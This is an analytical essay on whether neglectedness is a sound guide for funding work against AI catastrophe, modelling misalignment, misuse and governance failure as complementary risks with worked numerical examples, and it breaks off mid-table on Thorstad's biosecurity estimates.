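# Neglectedness as a Guide to AI Risk Funding When the Routes to Catastrophe Are Complements

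## The three factors and the assumption that causes are separable

Some philanthropic funders choose causes by scoring each on three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness measures how few resources a cause already receives. Funders count it in a cause's favour because the first money into a field usually achieves more than money added once the field is well funded. Donors who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can use the same factors. Suppose work against one route to catastrophe receives $100 million a year and work against another receives $10 million. Is that gap a reason to fund the second?

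The three routes to catastrophe are misalignment, misuse and failure of governance. In misalignment, an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests gains power that people cannot take back. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Governance fails when laws, institutions and agreements do not restrain those who build or control AI. A small group might then seize lasting power, or rival developers might race to release unsafe systems. These routes overlap, since a coup carried out with AI is a governance failure but arguably also misuse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks of general-purpose AI differently, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, into malicious use, malfunctions including loss of control, and systemic risks.

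80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, ranks world problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and lists misaligned AI, AI-enabled power grabs and AI-made weapons as separate problems. But a world that avoids one of these may still suffer another. How the three factors work determines whether it makes sense to score the problems separately.

### Where the factors came from

The factors came from a search for good causes that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, began in 2012 under the name GiveWell Labs. The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Its staff thought that most foundations chose their causes by personal feeling and only then became careful, although the choice of cause probably explained most of the difference in how much good they did. On 2 May 2012 they published a provisional list of what makes a good cause, which Open Philanthropy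 has kept online. It had four items: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be; a shortage of people who could close the gap through business, government or local giving; a shortage of other strong philanthropists; and good results from the strong philanthropists already there. The last two can conflict. If a cause already has many good funders, they may have taken the best opportunities, but their success is also some evidence that more opportunities exist.

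A week later Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reduced the list to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He named global catastrophic risks among his first priorities. Of 82 foundations the team had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. Apart from climate change, none worked on any other such risk.

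By May 2013 GiveWell was looking for significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". A year later, Karnofsky (2014) listed importance, tractability and crowdedness in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. He added that his team had not fully explored how the three relate. Tractability was especially hard to judge separately from crowdedness, because gaps in existing work are a reason to hope that a newcomer can change something. Coefficient Giving's current guide, *Strategic Cause Selection*, keeps all three factors but gives importance more weight than it had in the early years.

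### Three ratios and their product

At this stage the factors were headings for a discussion. 80,000 Hours turned them into quantities, working with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes them out as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
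- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done ÷ extra dollar. This is the marginal value of the cause, which is what a donor wants to know.

If a cause has R dollars, one more dollar raises its resources by a fraction 1/R. The third ratio, neglectedness, is therefore one divided by current resources. For the donor's two routes, it is one ten-millionth and one hundred-millionth, and it depends only on each route's budget.

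The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt presented the same factorisation in calculus notation in a 2016 talk. The middle term is an elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome for a one per cent change in an input. He had already derived the formula in a different way in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which considered a research problem that might be solved next year or might need a thousand times the work done so far. He assumed that if total investment to date is z, an extra dollar adds a k/z chance of a solution this year. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to scale, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and took the match as some evidence for them.

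In Cotton-Barratt's model, k is p divided by the natural logarithm of y/z, where p is the chance of success by the time investment reaches some larger total y. For the same p, raising the estimate of the work needed from 100 to 10,000 times the work done so far only halves k. Cotton-Barratt concluded that, if a solution is plausible at all, guesses about difficulty will rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. Budgets vary far more than that. Routes to the same AI catastrophe may well be similar in scale, and in that case comparing their budgets can easily settle the ranking.

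### Scoring the donor's two routes

Because the quantities differ so widely, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying ratios. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. For tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, the analyst estimates what share of the problem would be solved by doubling direct effort. An estimate of 1 per cent scores 4, and 10 per cent scores 6. A problem scores 14 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 1 per cent.

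Suppose that the donor's routes are alike in everything except money.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $100 million | $10 million |
| Scale: solving it cuts extinction risk by 1% | 14 | 14 |
| Solvability: a doubling solves 1% of it | 4 | 4 |
| Neglectedness | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 26 |

Route B scores two points higher, so a dollar there should do ten times as much good. The same ratio follows from the budgets, because solving 1 per cent of either problem requires doubling its budget, which costs $100 million on route A and $10 million on route B.

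80,000 Hours would not treat a tenfold lead as decisive. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differ by four points or more, and they regard a difference of three or less as a close call. The lead is also easy to lose. If doubling the effort on route B solved 0.1 per cent of the problem instead of 1 per cent, B's solvability score would drop to 2 and the totals would tie.

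### Why low spending is a sign of high marginal value

The product of the three ratios equals marginal value by definition, because the terms cancel. So the formula alone cannot show that a small budget is a good sign. If tractability fell in proportion to the budget, so that a smaller field made proportionately less progress from each doubling, this would offset the rise in 1/R and leave the product unchanged. The case for neglectedness therefore depends on the empirical assumption of diminishing returns.

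In his talk, Cotton-Barratt compared doing good to mining. The first people to reach a new goldfield pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and eventually large teams bring in heavy machinery. Those teams still find gold but work harder for each ounce. His example from AI safety was that the first book on superintelligence is a bigger event than the 101st.

The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If importance I and tractability T stay constant as a field grows, marginal value is I × T ÷ R, and summing it over all the dollars spent gives a total that grows as I × T × log R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* includes the same step. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of funding brings the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, at a tenth of the cost. The donor in the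 example should then keep funding route B until its budget matches A's, when the next dollar does equal good on either.

The assumption of logarithmic returns is supported by a model in which a field consists of many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold rise in difficulty contains about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the one before, but takes ten times as much effort to work through. Cotton-Barratt tried a version with 100 equally useful problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Logarithmic returns imply that a unit of effort achieves a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. When he spread effort evenly over all the unsolved problems, as people would if they could not tell easy from hard, the figure was about a quarter.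 The fit was worse between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where returns should have halved but fell only by a factor of 1.4.

Some evidence from real fields also supports logarithmic returns. If returns are logarithmic and spending grows exponentially, output should grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, pointed out that approvals of new drugs in the United States have grown roughly linearly, though he granted that other causes may be at work. He expected the rule to fail at the start and end of a field. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, but as the square root of the total in new ones.

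That difference is large enough to matter to the donor, since work on AI catastrophe is mostly young. One way to see how much is to let marginal value fall in proportion to R raised to the power −η, where η (eta) sets how steeply returns diminish. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1, and square-root returns the case η = 0.5. Open Philanthropy has used more than one value. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another forum post, it treats returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with η = 0.375. For two routes alike except in money, a tenfold gap in funding then means:

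| Assumption | η | Value of a dollar on route B, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 1 | 10 times |
| Square-root returns | 0.5 | about 3.2 times |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell | 0.375 | about 2.4 times |

Route B leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on an exponent that nobody has measured for AI safety. The same exponent therefore determines how much worse Route B could be in scale or tractability and still come out ahead.

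80,000 Hours adds that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. Critics dispute this condition and the definitions themselves. Even if we accept both, the argument so far has compared two curves, each depending only on its own route's budget. This assumes that funding route B does not change route A's curve.

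### Separable causes, complements and substitutes

Causes are separable when the value of work on one does not depend on how much is done on the others. Two lines of work are complements if each is worth more when more is done on the other, and substitutes if each is worth less.

For example, suppose one line of work has a chance a of succeeding and another has an independent chance b. A donor can raise a by 0.10. The benefit depends on how success in the two combines.

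| How the two combine | Total good | Gain when b = 0.9 | Gain when b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable: each success is worth 1 by itself | a + b | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complements: worth 1 only if both succeed | a × b | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Substitutes: worth 1 if at least one succeeds | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A malaria programme and a campaign for prison reform come close to fitting the first row. Each does the same good whether or not the other works, so a donor can score them separately without losing anything. A parachute and its harness belong in the second row, and two smoke alarms in one room belong in the third.

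Avoiding catastrophe from AI seems at first to fit the second row, since the world has to come through misalignment, misuse and failures of governance. But when 80,000 Hours gave power grabs their own entry, it wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that the problem might not add much if the other issues on the list "were adequately addressed". That would make work on power grabs partly a substitute for work on the rest. The same passage also makes the donor's argument that, because the area is so neglected, working on it might matter even more than working on AI takeover.

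The product of the three ratios gives the value of the next dollar even when causes are not separable, provided every other route is held at its present level. An analyst assumes separability when they estimate the importance of one route without taking account of the others. If a good future requires coming safely through misalignment, misuse and failures of governance, and the chances of doing so are a, b and c, then solving misalignment completely would raise the chance of a good future from a × b × c to b × c. If b and c are both 0.9, the gain is 0.81 × (1 − a). If both are 0.3, the gain is 0.09 × (1 − a), which is nine times smaller for the same value of a. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, a factor of nine is worth 1.9 points, nearly the same as a tenfold difference in funding.

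An error of that size carries over in full when a route is compared with a cause outside AI, such as malaria, but part of it cancels when two routes are compared with each other. A small gain in safety from misalignment is worth b × c and an equal gain in safety from misuse is worth a × c, so c cancels and the comparison depends on which route is already better protected. Budgets are not enough to determine this, because a route can receive little money and still be fairly safe if the danger is remote or governments already guard against it for other reasons.

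80,000 Hours advises in its article that an estimate of scale should ideally include the benefits that progress on one problem brings to others. But the scoring table has no column for these benefits, and nothing prompts an analyst who scores one problem at a time to ask how well related problems are covered.

The way funders divide the world into causes does not make those causes separable either. In 2013, GiveWell defined a cause as a set of problems that take overlapping knowledge to evaluate and are worked on by people who are likely to interact. That is a sensible way to organise a foundation's staff. But under this definition, an engineer who studies the goals of AI systems and a lawyer who drafts rules for their developers may well work on different causes, even if neither can secure a good outcome without the other.

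## Conceptual criticism of neglectedness as a guide to marginal value

Most critics of neglectedness have asked what we can infer about a single cause from its small budget. Few have asked whether causes are separable, although some of the critics' arguments also bear on that question.

### Does an analyst need to know the budget?

John Halstead of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued that nobody who can use the formal version of the three factors needs it. Analysts turn to the factors when they cannot estimate marginal value directly. But multiplying the three ratios gives marginal value, so anyone who can fill them in already knows what another $1 million would achieve. Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, made the same complaint by joking that an analyst could just as well multiply good done per dragon in Westeros by dragons in Westeros per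 dollar, since the dragons would cancel too.

One reader replied to Cooper that people use these ratios because they have found them easier to measure and compare than good done per dollar. Another, replying to Halstead, could not say what an extra $1,000 would achieve in AI safety, but could guess how good solving the problem would be and how much of it a doubling of effort would solve. Another commenter did not see the difference, since either estimate requires a view on how much money a solution would take. This objection is largely right for AI safety. Of the three factors, only current spending comes from records, and the effect of a doubling is as much a guess as the effect of an extra $1 million. The guess about doublings is more useful only if very different fields make similar progress each time their resources double, which is again the assumption of logarithmic returns.

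Working with doublings also introduces a small error, which a reader of Cooper's essay illustrated with cash transfers to a poor village. The first $1,000 brings each villager 5 units of benefit, and each further $1,000 brings 4, 3, 2 and 1. Everyone has already received $2,000, so another $1,000 is worth 3 units. A doubling to $4,000 would add 5 of the possible 15 units, or a third of the problem, and $1,000 pays for half a doubling. Multiplying the three factors therefore gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, which is less than the true 3 because the first half of a doubling achieves more than the second. If returns are logarithmic, small donations are worth about 1.44 times the estimate in every cause, so the ranking of causes doesn't change.

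Halstead preferred to estimate marginal value directly wherever possible. One of his examples came from the economist Lant Pritchett, who compared research on economic growth with an anti-poverty programme that returned $1.72 per dollar. Pritchett put the cost of all the world's economists at $300 billion over 50 years, and the gain from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. Halstead pointed out that if economists made that change just 4 percentage points more likely, they did more good per dollar than the programme. Their expected benefit would be $560 billion, or about $1.87 per dollar, and the calculation doesn't depend on how neglected economics is. But $1.87 is an average over the whole profession, and a donor today can only pay for additional economists. If returns diminish, the next dollar achieves less than the average, and the donor needs to know how large the field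 already is to judge how much less.

Halstead's objection concerns returns within one cause. His remedy could also account for dependence between causes, because an analyst estimating what another $1 million for route B would achieve under current conditions has to consider how dangerous the other routes are.

He still gave neglectedness a role. In the version he developed with colleagues at Founders Pledge, tractability means the share of a problem that each extra dollar solves. It depends on current spending, but also on the opposition the work meets, the political and economic incentives to solve the problem, and the coordination a solution requires. The analyst ranks problems by importance divided by current spending, compares the other factors as if the problems were equally well funded, and then judges whether these factors could overturn the ranking.

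For the donor's two routes, the first step puts B ahead by a factor of ten. But if route A is technical research on misalignment and route B is an agreement between rival governments, opposition and the need for coordination count heavily against B. Halstead offered no formula for the final judgement. He accepted that his method would often leave the ranking unclear, and thought analysts should expect this when they know so little about cost-effectiveness.

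A commenter objected to the first step because any cause with no funding gets an infinite score, and analysts can create such causes at will. One poor person who receives no aid is a wholly neglected "cause", yet helping that person does no more good than helping anyone else in poverty. Halstead called this an edge case and said people can still usefully compare malaria with diabetes. The objection has more force for the routes to AI catastrophe, because their boundaries are less definite than those of diseases.

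### Crowdedness as a position on a curve

Michael Wiebe also defined tractability as progress per extra dollar, but he dropped the word "neglected". In ordinary speech it means wrongly ignored, which makes the advice to fund neglected causes empty. He proposed "crowdedness", the number of dollars that a cause now receives, and made tractability depend on it:

marginal value = I × T(x)

Here I is importance, x is current spending on the cause, and T(x) is the share of the problem that one more dollar solves at that level of spending. Plotting marginal value against x gives a curve that slopes downwards if returns diminish. The area under the curve up to current spending is the total good that the spending has done. A donor finds where each cause is on its curve, funds the one with the highest marginal value, and continues until the marginal values are equal.

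One reader preferred to keep neglectedness as a separate factor so that donors would not forget how much others had already spent. Wiebe replied that x already represents this amount. His model is the 80,000 Hours formula with the second and third ratios multiplied together, but it makes some mistakes easier to avoid. The curves show that a crowded cause can still be the best one if its curve is high enough, and that a ranking holds only at current funding. Wiebe gives a hypothetical example in which AI risk was the best cause in 2013 and the money behind OpenAI then moved it down its curve.

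The donor does not know the returns curve. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that these curves differ in both shape and scale, which makes it difficult to infer the value of the next dollar from the money already spent. If one problem is much larger than another, its returns may fall more slowly. Returns on a route that receives $100 million could then have fallen less than returns on one that receives $10 million.

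### When returns do not diminish

Wiebe allowed for curves that rise over part of their length. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect more of them in philanthropy than in business. A firm with increasing returns can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals, so it will keep expanding until its returns stop increasing. A research institute with increasing returns has to convince donors that the next grant will achieve more than the last, and donors may not notice or respond. Politics also has increasing returns, because a bill needs a majority to pass. If the vote count is certain, winning over one more legislator achieves nothing unless that legislator completes the majority.

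A commenter on the post cited evidence that innovation requires more and more researchers, and the author replied with data on computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many as before. Returns per researcher have therefore fallen if progress is measured by percentage growth, but risen if it is measured by the number of transistors added. For AI catastrophe, the measure that matters is its probability, which nobody can count the way engineers count transistors.

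A new field may also have to spend a good deal before it achieves anything. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on either problem, but he later saw a disadvantage as well. Newcomers have to build the knowledge from nothing, every employee is a beginner without a mentor, and donors have never heard of the problem. By contrast, a charity that wants to run suicide hotlines can learn from people who already run them.

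Readers replied that a low score for tractability should capture all this. Šimčikas agreed that the formula stays true by definition, but found it confusing for new causes, where any spending is an infinite percentage increase. Another reader suggested that analysts consider the size of the donation. If four new causes each need $2 million before they achieve anything, splitting $4 million equally among them wastes it, while giving it all to one leaves $2 million for productive work.

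Šimčikas himself considered set-up costs a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh. In a route that receives $10 million a year, most set-up costs have probably been met already, so they matter more to someone proposing a new line of work within it. Donny Feng thinks that returns usually follow an S-shape, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau. He cites solar power, which supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity although renewable energy attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025. If he is right, returns can still be rising steeply even in a heavily funded field.

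The general defence against these examples is mathematical. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, whose title uses the initials of the three factors, a forum draft from October 2025, writes the factors as a chain of derivatives:

dG/d$ = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/d$

G is good done, P is the share of the problem solved and R is resources. The identity holds for any smooth curve, including one that stays flat until a field has paid its set-up costs, which answers the objection that the formula assumes diminishing returns. But the identity does not help a donor who knows only the two budgets, because if the curve can have any shape, a small R is not a sign of high marginal value.

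Set-up costs and S-shaped curves are about returns within one cause. Cooper's "clustered value problems", where nearly all the good comes when the last piece is in place, are harder to classify. Developing a vaccine is one example, and research on safe AI may be another, if any remaining flaw could lead to disaster. Someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so Cooper concluded that every unit of effort is worth the same and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

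That conclusion holds only if solving the problem takes a fixed total amount of effort. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, more effort raises the chance of finishing, and in Cotton-Barratt's model of this situation, the value of each extra dollar falls as investment grows. Cooper's description still captures an important point, that the pieces of a clustered problem are complements. Whether those pieces count as one cause depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. An analyst could treat misalignment, misuse and failure of governance as pieces of one clustered problem, "surviving advanced AI", or as three separate causes, in which case the value of work on each depends on progress on the others.

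### When something other than money is scarce

Joey Savoie's argument about limiting factors began as a criticism of importance as a criterion. *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* reports that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, examined a number of charities and found none that had stopped growing because too little of the problem was left to address. Surgery charities, for instance, run short of surgeons long before they run out of patients. If limits on staff, logistics and money will stop them before they reach 20 million people, it makes no difference whether 20 million or 200 million need an operation. A small budget may be a poor guide to marginal value for a similar reason, since a field may receive little money because few people can use it well.

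A reader who worked on wild animal welfare replied that charities can raise such limits at a cost. If helping each of the first 1,000 animals costs $10, and training more staff adds $5 for each animal after that, the later animals cost $15 each, which may still be good value. The same reader pointed out that AI alignment research had almost no researchers a few years earlier, and asked whether that meant nobody should have started it. Charity Entrepreneurship answered that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the fields that grew and forget those that never did. It also maintained that, other things being equal, a project is easier if it does not have to build a field first.

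Another commenter connected the argument to the theory of constraints, a management approach that treats effort on anything but the bottleneck as wasted. On this view, if a charity's bottleneck is logistics, doubling its funds without fixing the logistics would achieve nothing and might even further strain the people who manage them.

Surgeons and money are complements within one cause, and Wiebe would draw the shortage as a sudden drop in that cause's curve. But the missing input can belong to another cause. A test that detects dangerous capabilities in an AI system prevents little harm if no regulator or company will act on the result. Governance then limits what technical work can achieve, and the drop in technical work's curve moves when governance improves.

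### Why other funders stay away

A small budget may itself be evidence that a cause is poor. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* works this out in a model with logarithmic returns, in which

impact = (p + u) × ln r

The value of the next dollar given to a cause is (p + u)/r, where r is what others spend on it, p is its importance and tractability as the donor sees them, and u is the part the donor cannot see. If other people's funding is unrelated to u, the donor's best estimate is p/r, and neglectedness works as intended. But if other funders can see some of u and care about it, causes with small budgets tend to have low u.

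Suppose p is 1 for both of the donor's routes, and route B's small budget leads the donor to expect a u of −0.5 there and 0 on route A. The next million dollars is then worth 0.5/10 on B and 1/100 on A, so B's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. It disappears only if u on route B is −0.9, which would mean that B is worth a tenth of what it seems.

In the extreme case, all other funders share the donor's values and know as much as the donor does. They will have moved money until the next dollar does equal good in every cause they support, and left out only causes where it would do less. A small budget is then no reason to favor a cause, and a lack of any funding is evidence against it. Choosing among charities that a well-informed group of donors already supports may come close to this case.

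Readers debated the crux of this criticism in the comments on Cooper's essay. The usual argument for diminishing returns is that sensible people take the best opportunities within a field first. But if people are that sensible, they should also have chosen the best fields, and a crowded field would be a good sign. One reader replied that people choose much less rationally between causes than within them, and that correcting this is much of the point of effective altruism. Another added that returns diminish even if everyone else picks projects at random, because some of the best projects will have been taken by chance, leaving fewer good ones for a careful donor.

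The 2018 post recommends looking for causes that others neglect for a reason unrelated to whether the work would succeed, such as a difference in values. In the model, neglect predicted from that difference is as good a sign of marginal value as it would be if funding were random. This supports 80,000 Hours' condition that others must neglect a problem for bad reasons. The post also notes that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem, so differences in funding directly changed the total scores. If other funders know something about solvability, it should tend to be lower where budgets are small.

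The model treats each cause separately, but other funders may know that causes depend on one another. They might hold back from route B because they think work there will achieve little until route A is safer.

### Judging projects directly

Michael Dickens objected that donors mostly pay for particular projects, while the three factors describe problems. A donor who knows what a charity has achieved with its money can ask how strong the evidence for those results is and whether more money would achieve as much. Dickens used roughly this approach when he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising charity. He thought the three factors were useful for a first look at a cause, before anyone has studied its projects.

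Linsefors and Ace (2023) similarly argue in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that a donor who rejects a crowded problem may miss good work that nobody is funding. A defender of neglectedness can accept this and reply that the donor should have measured funding for that kind of work rather than for the whole problem. Every neglected field is part of some larger and better-funded one. The defence is sound, but it means that the donor has to study a field in some detail before the size of its budget is informative.

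Halstead accepted that studying every cause in detail takes time and that the factors can save some of it. Between two problems that seem to differ only in importance and current spending, he would favour the larger, less crowded one. Cooper also conceded that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field if all else is equal, but considered it one weak indicator among many. A reader defended the indicator by arguing that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work anyway. Cooper answered that this depends on how much of the necessary work is already covered, so a field with many people can still have more unfilled places than a small one.

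In the same discussion, someone replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours said that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. The organisation already thought the gap was smaller than the raw scores implied. This is a reasonable use of a simple heuristic, and the case for it is strongest where direct estimates are least reliable. Estimates for work on AI catastrophe are among the least reliable, since no charity can point to a record of catastrophes prevented.

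Dickens's approach, like Halstead's, could account for dependence, but an analyst who relies on past results can easily miss it. A project's record shows what it achieved while other risks were at their former level. If those risks have since grown or shrunk, the same work may now be worth much less or much more.

### What a curve for one cause cannot represent

Suppose a good future requires avoiding catastrophe through both route A and route B, with chances a and b, so that the chance of a good future is a × b. If x million dollars have already been spent on B, the next million raises b by about 0.1/x, which is 0.01 at the current $10 million. The value of that million is then a × 0.1/x. For any fixed a, this is one of Wiebe's curves, with a as the importance of route B. If a is 0.3, the next million on B at current spending adds 0.003 to the chance of a good future.

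Now suppose other people's work raises a to 0.9. The next million on B then adds 0.009, although spending on B has not changed. To get that value from the old curve, an analyst would have to pretend that spending on B had fallen by two-thirds, to about $3.3 million. If the two routes were substitutes, the same improvement in A would cut the value of work on B to a seventh. A function of x alone cannot give two values for the same x, so Wiebe's curve can represent dependence at one moment but not how that dependence changes.

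Wiebe treated importance as constant, and here it is constant in b, since each extra point of safety on route B is worth the same whether b is high or low. But its worth changes with a, which does not appear in his formula. The chain of derivatives also omits this dependence, because it varies spending on one cause and holds everything else fixed.

*A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, another forum post, defines total good as a function of several outcomes, such as the level of carbon dioxide and the number of animals in factory farms. It argues that the usual view assumes diminishing returns to effort but a constant amount of good from each unit of an outcome. The second assumption fails if total good is a × b, because each unit of b then adds an amount of good equal to a. *Replace neglectedness* (2023) describes a case in which the value of one kind of work rises with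 progress on another. As humanity reduces the risk of extinction, the expected number of future people grows, and so does the importance of anything that would benefit them.

To fix this, the donor can let the importance of route B depend on how safe the other routes are. The donor can then still compare the value of the next dollar on each route, but has to revisit B's score whenever another route becomes safer or more dangerous, even if B's own budget hasn't changed.

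## Formal models: how the risk left on other routes changes the value of work on one

When every route to catastrophe is fairly safe, a donor can score each one separately and lose little accuracy. But when total risk is very high, the risk left on the other routes can affect the value of work on one route more than a tenfold gap in funding does.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Let a, b and c again stand for the chances of surviving misalignment, misuse and failures of governance. If the three are independent, meaning that the outcome on one route doesn't change the chances on the others, the chance of surviving all three is a × b × c. Raising a by d therefore adds d × b × c to that chance, whatever the starting value of a.

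| Survival on the three routes | Overall survival | Gain from one more percentage point on the first route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 64.8% | 0.81 points |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.04 points |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 16.2% | 0.81 points |

If the world starts in the second row and other people's work moves it to the third, a point gained on the first route becomes about twenty times as valuable (0.81 ÷ 0.04 = 20.25), even though that route's own budget and difficulty haven't changed. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a factor of twenty is worth 2.6 points, while a tenfold gap in funding is worth 2.

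How much a dangerous world reduces the value of work on one route also depends on how we measure progress. Removing one percentage point of risk from the first route is worth a twentieth as much in the second row as in the first. But if a grant instead removes a tenth of the remaining risk on that route, it removes 2 points in the first row, which adds 1.62 points to the overall chance of survival, and 8 points in the second, which adds 0.32. The grant is then worth about a fifth as much in the dangerous world, because there is more risk for it to remove. Analysts who define tractability as the share of a problem solved use this second measure.

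Small risks behave differently because they rarely overlap. If the risks on the three routes are p, q and s, the overall risk is

p + q + s − (pq + ps + qs) + pqs

and the products are tiny when the risks themselves are small.

| Risk on each route | Sum of the three | Actual overall risk | Gain from removing one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 10% | 30% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
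| 50% | 150% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

An analyst who scored the routes separately would credit the removal of one risk with 1, 10 or 50 points. This overstates the value by about 2 per cent in the first row and 23 per cent in the second, and gives four times the correct value in the third. Comparisons between routes are distorted even less while risks are low. If no route carries a risk above 10 per cent, a point gained on one can be worth at most 11 per cent more than a point gained on another.

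Published estimates of the danger mostly fall between these cases. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and Martin Rees's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that civilisation collapses by then. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's potential. If three equal and independent routes made up all of Ord's one in six, raising the chance of surviving one route by one percentage point would raise overall survival by 0.89 points. With Rees's figure, the gain would be 0.63 points. Both discounts are small compared with the uncertainty about tractability, and a factor of twenty would require much more pessimistic estimates.

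### Increasing returns when catastrophe is overdetermined

In Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considers a high-risk case with four independent existential risks of 50 per cent each. The chance of surviving all four is one in sixteen, so the total risk is 93.75 per cent. Removing the risks one at a time lowers the total to 87.5, 75, 50 and finally 0 per cent. Each removal doubles the chance of survival, so the last reduces the total risk by eight times as much as the first.

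The same thing happens if people work on all four at once. Halving each risk to 25 per cent lowers the total by about 25 points, to 68 per cent. Halving each again lowers the total by a further 27 points, to 41 per cent, although the second round removes only half as much from each risk. The first round achieves less for its size because, at the start, a world that escapes one danger will probably suffer a catastrophe from another.

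These increasing returns arise because reducing one risk makes work on another more valuable, so they can coexist with the diminishing returns within a single field that underlie neglectedness. The tenth million spent on preventing misuse may reduce that risk less than the first did, but still improve the overall chance of survival more if misalignment has become much less likely in the meantime.

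Ord also showed that large risks deserve more priority than their size suggests. If two independent risks are 10 and 20 per cent, removing the larger raises overall survival by 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percentage points, and removing the smaller raises it by 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 points. The larger is therefore 2.25 times as important, although it is only twice as likely. For risks of 10 and 90 per cent, the larger is 81 times as important. Cutting the 90 per cent risk by one percentage point raises survival nine times as much as cutting the 10 per cent risk by one point.

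That last result could strengthen or reverse a case based on neglectedness. If the route with little money carries the 90 per cent risk, the donor has another reason to fund it. If it carries the 10 per cent risk, the ninefold disadvantage nearly cancels its tenfold advantage under logarithmic returns, assuming each doubling of funding cuts either risk by the same number of percentage points. How to divide a budget when money changes both risks is a separate problem. Ord's effects fade as the risks shrink, for the reason the second table shows.

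### Risks in later centuries

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that analysts greatly overrate the value of reducing any one risk when they forget that the world must survive later dangers as well as present ones. Thorstad's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the usual view among people who think existential risk is high, who take high risk as a reason to work on it.

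The simplest version of his argument, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model that he took from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Adding up the centuries that humanity can expect to survive gives

value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by an amount f, without changing later risks, is worth f × v ÷ r. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth 100 times as much when r is 0.2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. If f is instead the fraction of this century's risk that the work removes, the work is worth f × v whatever r is. Halving a 20 per cent risk then does as much good as halving a 2 per cent risk.

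In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applied this reasoning to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1 per cent of its level in every century. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last for a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad kept their figures but exposed this future to other dangers as well. If biological risk per century is b and total risk is r, the programme adds approximately

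10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r²

life-years. Using one of their three estimates of biological risk, he obtained the following costs.

| Assumption about other risks | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, without background risk | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century | $18 to $50 |
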